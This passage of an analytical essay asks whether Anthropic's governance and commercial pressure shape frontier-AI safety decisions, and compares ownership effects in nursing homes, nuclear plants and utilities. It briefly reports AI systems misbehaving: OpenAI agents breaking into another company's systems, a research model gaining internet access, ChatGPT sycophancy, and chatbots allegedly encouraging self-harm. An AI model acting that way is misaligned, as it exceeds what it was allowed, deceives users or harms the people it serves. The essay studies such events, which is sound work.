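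These gifts could do a great deal of good, but they don't restrain Anthropic's decisions about its models. The fund's shares carry no general votes, and the fund will have more to give away if the share price rises. Giving away most of their shares would reduce the founders' personal gain from a risky release, which addresses part of the worry about the profit motive. But each founder would still have about $4 billion of shares at the offering price, and a founder who wants more money for good causes might also prefer faster growth. The pledges don't address the worry about unaccountable power, because the founders keep their 50.1% after giving the shares away.

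### Does the design protect the mission or the founders?

Supporters of the design argue that a company needs protection from the stock market to make unprofitable decisions for the sake of safety. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. At many listed companies, a result like this would bring calls for new directors or lower spending. Anthropic's shareholders can make such demands but can't enforce them.

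The share sale has also made Anthropic somewhat less dependent on its suppliers. Zinner reports that Google and the chipmaker AMD bought shares for $12.5 billion, money that Anthropic could otherwise have drawn only later and under certain conditions. A fall in the share price can't take away the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the public and private sales. But a lasting fall would make it harder to sell more shares or to attract staff with them, so investors without votes still have some influence.

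Investors in other companies haven't clearly lost money by accepting weak voting rights. According to Jay Ritter's figures, technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class did about 2.4 points worse. The difference may only mean that the most promising companies can persuade investors to give up votes, so it is weak evidence that founder control improves performance and no evidence about safety.

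Critics reply that protecting Anthropic from investors doesn't commit it to a mission. Popular AI warns that a small group's judgement will shape the company's models for years. Secrecy adds to this concern, and loops has called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, because the voting agreement might oblige the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, writes that the mission "needs machinery", by which critics generally mean procedures that work even when the people in charge would rather ignore them.

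Mowshowitz thinks the trust's members make a good body for general corporate governance but not for AI safety. The same objection could be made to the board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. A machine learning professor chairs the equivalent committee at OpenAI, and Christiano sits on it. Trustees and directors with other backgrounds can hire experts, and they may be better at spotting evasive managers or political risks. But they will probably find it harder to challenge the founders on a technical question, such as whether a test for deceptive behaviour is good enough.

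Neither side can point to a case that settles whether the trust and charter can bind Anthropic. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who has the power to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. The trust has never publicly forced the company to accept a large loss. Careful behaviour by Anthropic is only weak evidence that the trust works, because founders who care about safety might have behaved the same way without it. The trust matters most if the founders change their minds or their successors care less about safety.

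### What a real test would look like

A convincing test of the trust would involve a disagreement with the founders. Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $15 billion, a rival is weeks from releasing something similar, and the founders consider the remaining safety tests unnecessary. The trust's four directors vote to delay the release, or the trustees replace a director who refuses to vote for the delay. If the delay lasts until the tests are finished, even though staff object and the share price falls, the trust will have changed an important decision.

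The trust would fail the test if its directors gave in without new evidence about the model, or if the founders and employees used the failsafe to take away its powers. A quiet compromise would be much harder to interpret, because the directors might have won a useful delay or accepted a few days that the founders didn't mind losing. Outsiders could tell the difference only if Anthropic published how long the delay lasted, what it cost and who had opposed it.

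Smaller events could also provide some evidence. The trustees could appoint a director with a record of criticising Anthropic, or fill a vacancy quickly enough to keep their majority. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue over a release and obtain internal records showing how the directors weighed safety against revenue. Even if the shareholder lost, the public might learn more about how the charter affects decisions than it can from the prospectus.

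## How have commercial developers behaved when safety was costly?

Charters and voting rights determine what a developer's directors may do, but we can learn how developers actually behave from decisions in which safety conflicted with commercial interest. A case is most informative if the company had made a promise beforehand, keeping it would have been expensive, and nobody outside was forcing the choice. Few real cases meet all of these conditions.

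### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power rose tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

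OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised and repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

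OpenAI made this promise voluntarily, and nobody could enforce it. Keeping it would have left fewer chips for products and for training the next model. This tradeoff is consistent with the worry about the profit motive, but equally consistent with rivalry, because the same chips helped OpenAI stay ahead of Google and Anthropic.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more far-reaching promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that keeping the promise would make it fall behind other developers and do little to reduce the overall risk. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, describes the result as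 a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, denied that the company had given in to market incentives and called the change a pragmatic response to new circumstances. He had hoped in 2023 that rivals would adopt similar policies. Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming website, notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of about $380 billion. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

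Anthropic could raise $30 billion in a month, so it didn't need to weaken its safety policy to survive. But investors were funding it as a frontier developer, and a long pause would have put that position at risk. If it had fallen behind, Anthropic would have lost both money and influence over how others build AI, which makes Kaplan's explanation hard to separate from Khlaaf's.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. All four companies did this despite their different structures, so pressure from rivals explains the change better than the demands of any one company's investors.

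By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of a slowdown or pause, but none had offered to go first. Their condition was that well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify, which would be very hard to meet.

### Harm to users

Khlaaf also thinks that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm chatbots do now. Most of the lawsuits about such harm concern OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions,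 gave dangerous medical advice, and helped, or failed to discourage, users who were considering suicide or violence. More than a dozen private suits are also under way. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

These are allegations, but OpenAI has admitted to one related mistake. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it went ahead because users in a trial seemed to like the new version. It withdrew the update within days. The mistake was public and easy to correct, so the quick reversal is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a hidden danger in a very profitable product.

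Lawsuits seem to change what companies offer. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after being sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. But Strauss and colleagues point out that Meta allowed its chatbots to engage in explicit romantic role play even after families had sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

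Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it reported that the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million. Anyone with an unpaid claim may have to compete with other creditors for that money, a small-scale example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

The profit motive explains these cases better than it explains the weakened pledges to pause. A company that wants many loyal users has a reason to make its product hard to leave, but it can keep up in the race towards superhuman AI without teenagers becoming attached to its chatbot.

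### Models held back and revenue refused

Developers have also accepted losses that their critics tend to overlook. In October 2026 Dario Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's handling of complaints about an AI bill it was promoting. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

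The most important case concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser and could write programs to exploit them. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that there were around forty of these companies and that an unauthorised group gained access through a contractor's account on the day of the announcement.

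Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the delay. This seems plausible. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If we measure the lead from February to October, Anthropic did not sell the model to most customers for four of its eight months.

No law required the delay, although Anthropic may have acted partly out of fear of the consequences. If criminals had used a freely available Mythos to attack banks or hospitals, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably government action. The US Commerce Department did order it to suspend Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, within days of its release in June. The limited programme also gave Anthropic publicity and grateful corporate customers. Even so, a company that cared only about revenue would probably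 have tried to sell the model sooner.

Amodei also said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. But Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in September to interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60% less often. Meanwhile, OpenAI was warning customers that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's filters may have become more accurate without becoming weaker, but outsiders can't tell unless they know how many dangerous requests now get through.

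Anthropic's refusal of the US military's terms is harder to explain by outside pressure, because the Pentagon was pressing for unrestricted use of the company's model. Anthropic objected to the model's use in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The contract had a ceiling of $200 million when the Defense Department announced it in July 2025, which is small next to Anthropic's revenue, but angering the government may cost the company more. The Next Web notes that competitors willing to accept fewer restrictions signed deals with the Pentagon, and argues that Anthropic's caution made it a target.

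Anthropic still supplied technology for military use. Interviewers later pressed Amodei about its possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic can't tell whether a customer respects its limits if it can't see how the customer uses its model.

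### Pauses in training

OpenAI stopped part of its own work twice in the second half of 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. After a research model later gained limited internet access, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it has built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

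The August pause was a smaller sacrifice than it may appear. Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra. The September pause covered more of the company's work but lasted only eleven days. Customers could keep using existing models throughout.

Both pauses also followed accidents. A developer that loses control of its agents has selfish reasons to stop, because the agents may damage its own computers or expose it to lawsuits such as the one California later brought over the July break-in. The pauses suggest that OpenAI reacts to failures it can see, but we can't infer from them whether it would give up revenue over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

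Anthropic's delay of its next model is more informative. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the files that contain what a model has learned) from theft. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from teams that make models more capable.

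Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller given Anthropic's current pace. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by the research nonprofit METR that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would do the equivalent of 104 weeks of work at its old pace in a year. Stopping completely for six weeks would reduce that to 92, still 40 more than at last year's pace. Anthropic has paused only the pretraining of one model.

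The delay partly contradicts Mowshowitz, who had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But Anthropic announced it at a convenient time, eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had already collected the money from the sale and outside shareholders could not replace the directors. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

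### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and is recklessly trying to gain power. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several people who want AI development to go faster, and Oliver Hart, one of the two economists behind the theory of amoral drift.

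In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakening its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the first charge, since he describes self-improvement as the core of the business plan. The February policy change is documented. The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's own bill was too weak, but Amodei counts the company's role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, among its costly decisions.

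Some signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. But most are academics and campaigners with no obvious stake in a rival. They complain that Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to win investors, staff and political influence while it takes part in the same race as other developers. They don't claim that those developers are safer.

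Anthropic began defending its record before the statement appeared. In September a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports a spokesperson's reply that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei argued that the size of the danger depends on how developers build AI, and that a general halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

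Amodei's argument depends on what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier raises the standards of the whole industry. The record on this is uneven. In the otherwise critical essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Five American developers have published or expanded their safety frameworks, although the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. But the leading companies all weakened their pledges to pause.

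### Two comparisons of developers

Comparing companies might show whether legal form affects behaviour. Lévesque found that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", and attributes this to their need to keep raising money to train and run their models.

Her study is a legal scholar's qualitative assessment, without a scoring system that others could apply. The word "any" is too strong, because Anthropic held back Mythos and refused the Pentagon's terms. The study appeared on 19 November, before Amodei announced the delay to pretraining. But her broader point fits the weakened pledges to pause, where three companies with different legal forms made much the same decision. All three compete and need capital, so the comparison can't show which pressure is responsible, or how a developer without investors would behave.

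The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses developers more systematically. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall results and three of the six domains.

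| Developer | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | F | F | Yes |
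| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The two developers with mission guardians come first, but this is weak evidence that guardians help, because the scores of ordinary companies differ by more than the gap between OpenAI and the best of them. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only 0.27 points, while Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69, even though both Google DeepMind and Meta belong to listed corporations whose founders hold special voting shares.

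Company structure also counts towards the score as one of the governance indicators, so Anthropic gets credit for having a trust whether or not the trust has changed any decision. The risk assessment grades are a fairer test because they cover the safety tests that companies have carried out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment.

Scores on the index depend on openness as well as safety. The five developers that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Secretive companies may well be less careful, but they may also do work that the reviewers could not credit. One of the indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a developer can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

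The institute's chair, its president and one of the seven reviewers later signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. This is consistent with Anthropic's first place, because someone can give the top developer a C+ and still believe that no leading developer is safe. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how much the reviewers disagreed. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July break-in, OpenAI's two pauses or Anthropic's delay.

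### Profit, rivalry or sincere belief?

To measure the effect of private capital, we would need a frontier developer that didn't depend on commercial success, and there isn't one. DeepSeek comes closest in one respect, because for years it relied on its founder's hedge fund rather than outside investors. Its failing grade suggests that freedom from outside investors doesn't guarantee caution. But a hedge fund is private capital too, and DeepSeek also has fewer chips than its American rivals and operates under different laws.

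In Strauss and colleagues' data, roughly a sixth of the leading companies' papers on generative AI dealt with safety or reliability, compared with about an eighth of those from six American universities, which have no investors but also don't build frontier models. Companies choose what to publish, and their safety papers increasingly focus on tests before release and neglect what happens to users afterwards. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that commercial developers ignore safety research.

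Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether a developer acted for profit or out of fear of its rivals. A developer needs revenue to buy chips, and chips to keep up with rivals and earn more revenue. The two motives would lead to different behaviour if a credible agreement slowed every developer equally. A company that feared only its rivals would welcome the agreement, while one that wanted faster returns would resist it or look for loopholes. Developers' public support for a coordinated slowdown is therefore consistent with rivalry as the motive, but they have not had to give up anything for it so far.

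Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei began calling for a slower pace when Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. The leading company can benefit from a slowdown that applies to every company, because it may keep its lead. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but support from a company that was behind, and would stay behind as a result, would be better evidence of sincerity.

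A company acting on sincere beliefs can also look greedy. According to CA23, Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. Until it reached that point, it would raise money, sell products and train new models much as a profit-seeking company would. CA23 argues that the strategy is deeply flawed and predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month.

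Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement against Anthropic. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that people who join a dangerous race because they can't stop it have an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. By this standard, a developer's lobbying may be better evidence of its sincerity than its safety research. A company that believed its own warnings would spend heavily on lobbying for rules that bind its competitors, and would accept rules that hurt its own business.

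A single decision cannot settle what drives a company. Suppose someone thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be a company that would accept a large loss for safety or one that cares only about its image. If the first kind of company would announce a six-week delay with 60% probability and the second with 30%, the announcement should raise this person's confidence that Anthropic is the first kind from 50% to 67%. A six-month delay should raise it much further, because few companies would accept one for publicity.

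The publicly known cases are also a biased sample. Companies publicise their restraint, and former employees, journalists and lawyers publicise failures, but the public may never learn of a private argument over testing if the release goes ahead. Most of the restraint described here comes from two leading companies that could still raise large sums. In the models and the laboratory experiment discussed earlier, competitors who fall behind are more inclined to take risks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to choose between an expensive safety measure and its survival as a frontier developer.

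## Does ownership change how safely organisations behave in other industries?

No frontier developer is free of commercial pressure, so other industries offer better comparisons. Nursing homes, hospitals, power plants and water utilities have several kinds of owner, and some have changed owners while similar ones have not. The results are mixed. Some profit-seeking owners seem to have increased deaths in nursing homes, but stronger profit incentives did no measurable harm at nuclear plants, and public owners broke environmental rules slightly more often than private ones.

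### Nursing homes that private equity firms bought

Private equity firms buy whole companies, mostly with borrowed money, and usually sell them after three to seven years. The firms' managers typically keep 20% of the gain. If the profit motive harms safety anywhere, it should do so when these firms own care providers, because the patients are frail and their families can't easily judge the care.

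Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) examined 128 deals in which private equity firms bought 1,674 American nursing homes, in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. They compared these homes with other for-profit homes, using records of 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. About one in six patients died during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

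Deaths rose by only 2% after private equity firms bought homes, compared with the change at other homes. But the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which could hide worse care. The researchers therefore made use of patients' tendency to choose a home nearby. People who live closer to a private equity home are more likely to go there but are no sicker than people who live further away, so if they die more often, their earlier health is unlikely to be the reason. This method gives an increase of 11%, or about two extra deaths for every hundred patients.

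From this, Gupta and colleagues calculate that private equity ownership caused about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The same calculation with the simple estimate would give roughly 3,400, so the total depends heavily on the distance method. The 11% figure remained similar when they looked only at chains that were already large before the purchase, so small homes joining big companies are unlikely to be the cause. They could not fully correct for how private equity firms choose homes, which tended to be larger, urban and poorly rated. The result may not apply to the homes these firms passed over.

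The staffing changes suggest how the harm came about. Hours worked by frontline nursing staff, who help patients move, wash and use the toilet, fell by about 3%, while those worked by registered nurses, the most highly trained group, rose by about 10%. Regulators monitor registered nurse staffing closely, and a home can't receive Medicare payments without enough of them. The new owners apparently cut staffing where regulators paid less attention. Deaths rose proportionally most among the healthier patients, who depend more on everyday help than on medical treatment.

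Debt seems to have made things worse. After a purchase, interest payments more than tripled. Rent rose by 77% because new owners often sold the buildings and had the homes rent them back. Staffing and quality ratings fell further at homes that already had large liabilities. In the best-known case, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain eventually couldn't pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018.

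Profit-seeking investors don't all behave the same way. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity investments* found that total wages at American nursing homes were 8% lower after private equity firms invested, but 3% higher after investment by real estate trusts, which also seek profit. In primary care, *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought doctors' practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% rise in adverse events, such as falls and infections, at hospitals after private equity firms bought them, relative to other hospitals.

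### For-profit and nonprofit care

Because Gupta and colleagues studied only for-profit homes, their results can't show whether a nonprofit would have done better. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, an Australian study, compares the two. In cities, residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes, and in nearby regional areas their risk was 17% higher. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses, but the residents may have differed in other ways. There was no significant difference in emergency visits or unplanned hospital stays.

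There is more evidence on hospitals, but it is less consistent. In *Does Ownership Matter?*, Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014) found nine systematic reviews of health care providers that met their standards. According to the summary in *Comparing public and private providers*, for-profit providers had higher death rates than nonprofits and also received higher payments, while neither group differed clearly from public providers. This broadly fits Hansmann's theory that nonprofits have an advantage where buyers can't check quality. But Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2008) reviewed 31 studies of American hospitals and found that the combined result depended on which studies were included.

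More recent work shows that for-profit hospitals can do worse on one measure and better on another, so a single average can mislead. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found worse nurse staffing at for-profit hospitals, where 71% of nurses said staffing levels were unsafe, compared with 54% at nonprofits. Burnout was also more common (53%, against 44%). For heart attack patients, *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found a slightly lower in-hospital death rate at for-profits (6.26%, against 6.53%) but more unplanned readmissions afterwards.

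### Nuclear plants with stronger profit incentives

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept any profit, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety. Most of the sellers were themselves shareholder-owned, so the sales are evidence about the effect of a stronger profit incentive, not about privatisation.

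*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that were sold and at those that were not. This comparison controls for nationwide trends and permanent differences between plants. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold: they had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers found that these reactors also produced considerably more electricity after the sales.

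In an article for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the reactors' new owners took more care because outages now cost them more. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour more than it costs to run. The owner loses $720,000 for each day the reactor is shut down, or about $43 million over 60 days, before repairs. Under regulated prices, a utility could often recover much of its cost from customers. An owner who sells at market prices therefore has a stronger reason to pay for maintenance, which also prevents many accidents.

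Hausman did not test this explanation directly, and she attaches conditions to it. The regulator must be willing and able to close an unsafe plant, since otherwise an owner could keep selling power after a warning sign. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so the market alone gives them too little reason to be careful. The data cover small failures, which presumably become more common as the risk of disaster rises, but nobody can measure that risk directly.

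Hausman's result is also weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in her data and method, and found that the sales had a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that the sales did no visible harm is stronger than the evidence that they made reactors safer. These data don't support the fear that profit-seeking operators would run the plants recklessly.

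### Public owners and environmental law

If profit were the main reason organisations harm outsiders, publicly owned ones should pollute less and follow the rules more closely. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act (2000 to 2011) and 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act (2010 to 2013). They controlled for size, state, year, local incomes and other factors.

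| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital becomes a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Clean-air violator receives any punishment | 1% less likely | No |
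| Clean-air violator receives a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water utility that breaks the rules faces formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

The gaps are smaller than these percentages suggest. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a typical year, so 20% more means roughly one extra violator per hundred. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large source of air pollution, the difference in violations was no longer significant. Public hospitals and utilities may also have older equipment or poorer users in ways the study could not fully control for. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that public owners are better, though it only weakly supports the claim that they are much worse.

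The first part of Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is that public agencies find it harder to pay for compliance. A private water company can usually add the cost of a new filter to its customers' bills. The manager of a city utility needs politicians to approve higher charges, and they may prefer to keep bills low before an election.

Second, the usual penalties don't work as well against public agencies. If the environmental regulator fines a city utility $1 million, the residents it is supposed to protect pay the fine. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to shut down a town's only water supply or the US Navy. Public agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of disputes over its Tellico Dam, which conflicted with the law on endangered species, and then obtained an exemption through legislation. In 1977 the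 political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal warned that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky calls privatisation one possible remedy and also suggests giving public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

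### What decides whether the owner matters

Four conditions explain most of the pattern: whether outsiders can see poor quality, whether an accident stops revenue, whether a regulator can impose effective penalties, and how much the owner must pay out regardless of performance. The evidence is uneven. Gupta and colleagues directly compared nursing homes with more and less debt, while Hausman's account of lost revenue and Konisky and Teodoro's account of weak penalties are explanations that fit their results. The table applies the four conditions to each industry.

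| Condition | Nursing homes under private equity | Nuclear plants sold to independent producers | Public water utilities | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders see poor quality? | Partly; official ratings exist, but patients barely respond to them | Malfunctions yes, the risk of disaster no | Yes, if the utility does the required tests | Everyday errors yes, skipped safety tests mostly no |
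| Does an accident stop revenue? | Rarely; Medicare pays by the day | Yes, if the plant has to shut down | Rarely | Only if a model has to come off the market |
| Can the regulator hurt the owner? | Mainly on what it measures | Yes, it can close the plant | Less than it could hurt a private company | Occasionally, with little routine inspection |
| Are there heavy fixed payments? | Yes, in interest and rent | Not part of the study | Not part of the study | Yes, mostly for computing |

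Families seldom choose a nursing home by its official star rating, even though the rating is public. Publishing safety grades for AI developers might therefore change less than people hope. Large companies that buy AI should respond better to safety information than families do, because their technical staff can test a model themselves. But they will test mainly for failures that would hurt their own business.

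Nursing homes hired more registered nurses, whom regulators counted, and cut the hours of other staff. If safety rules require an AI developer to pass a fixed list of tests, it could likewise pass them and spend less on dangers the tests don't cover.

An accident costs an AI developer much less revenue than it costs a reactor owner. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into another company's systems, but it kept selling its existing models. The Commerce Department's order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 was more like a reactor shutdown, because it took a product off the market. Developers would have more reason to prevent serious failures if they expected such an order after each one.

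Even then, the nuclear comparison applies only partly to AI. Good maintenance makes a reactor safer and more productive, so the owner's interest and the public's largely coincide. A more reliable AI model also sells better, but safeguards against misuse can drive customers away, as Anthropic found when its filters interrupted legitimate biology work. Stronger profit incentives would probably make models more reliable, but not harder to use for building weapons.

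AI developers have fixed payments to make, so their position is somewhat like that of an indebted nursing home. Anthropic, for example, has to pay for most of the computing it has ordered whether or not a new model is ready. But AI investors have put cash into the developers, whereas private equity firms took cash out of nursing homes. The pressure on developers would become much more like ManorCare's if revenue stopped growing and investors stopped buying new shares.

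### Where the comparison breaks down

These studies count patient deaths, small malfunctions and broken rules, all of which happen often enough to compare. They don't measure the risk that worries people most about AI, which is a disaster that has never happened. An owner could do well on every one of these measures and still run a higher risk of such a disaster. We also can't use the size of the effects, such as an 11% rise in deaths at nursing homes, to estimate how much more dangerous a profit-seeking AI developer would be than a nonprofit one.

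The harms also fall on different people. Nursing home patients are customers, or someone pays for their care, whereas a dangerous AI model may mostly harm people who never used it. Air pollution is the closest of these cases to AI, because the victims live downwind and may have no dealings with the plant. Public ownership did not reduce pollution violations. Owners who don't seek profit may still neglect outsiders when someone has to approve the money to protect them.

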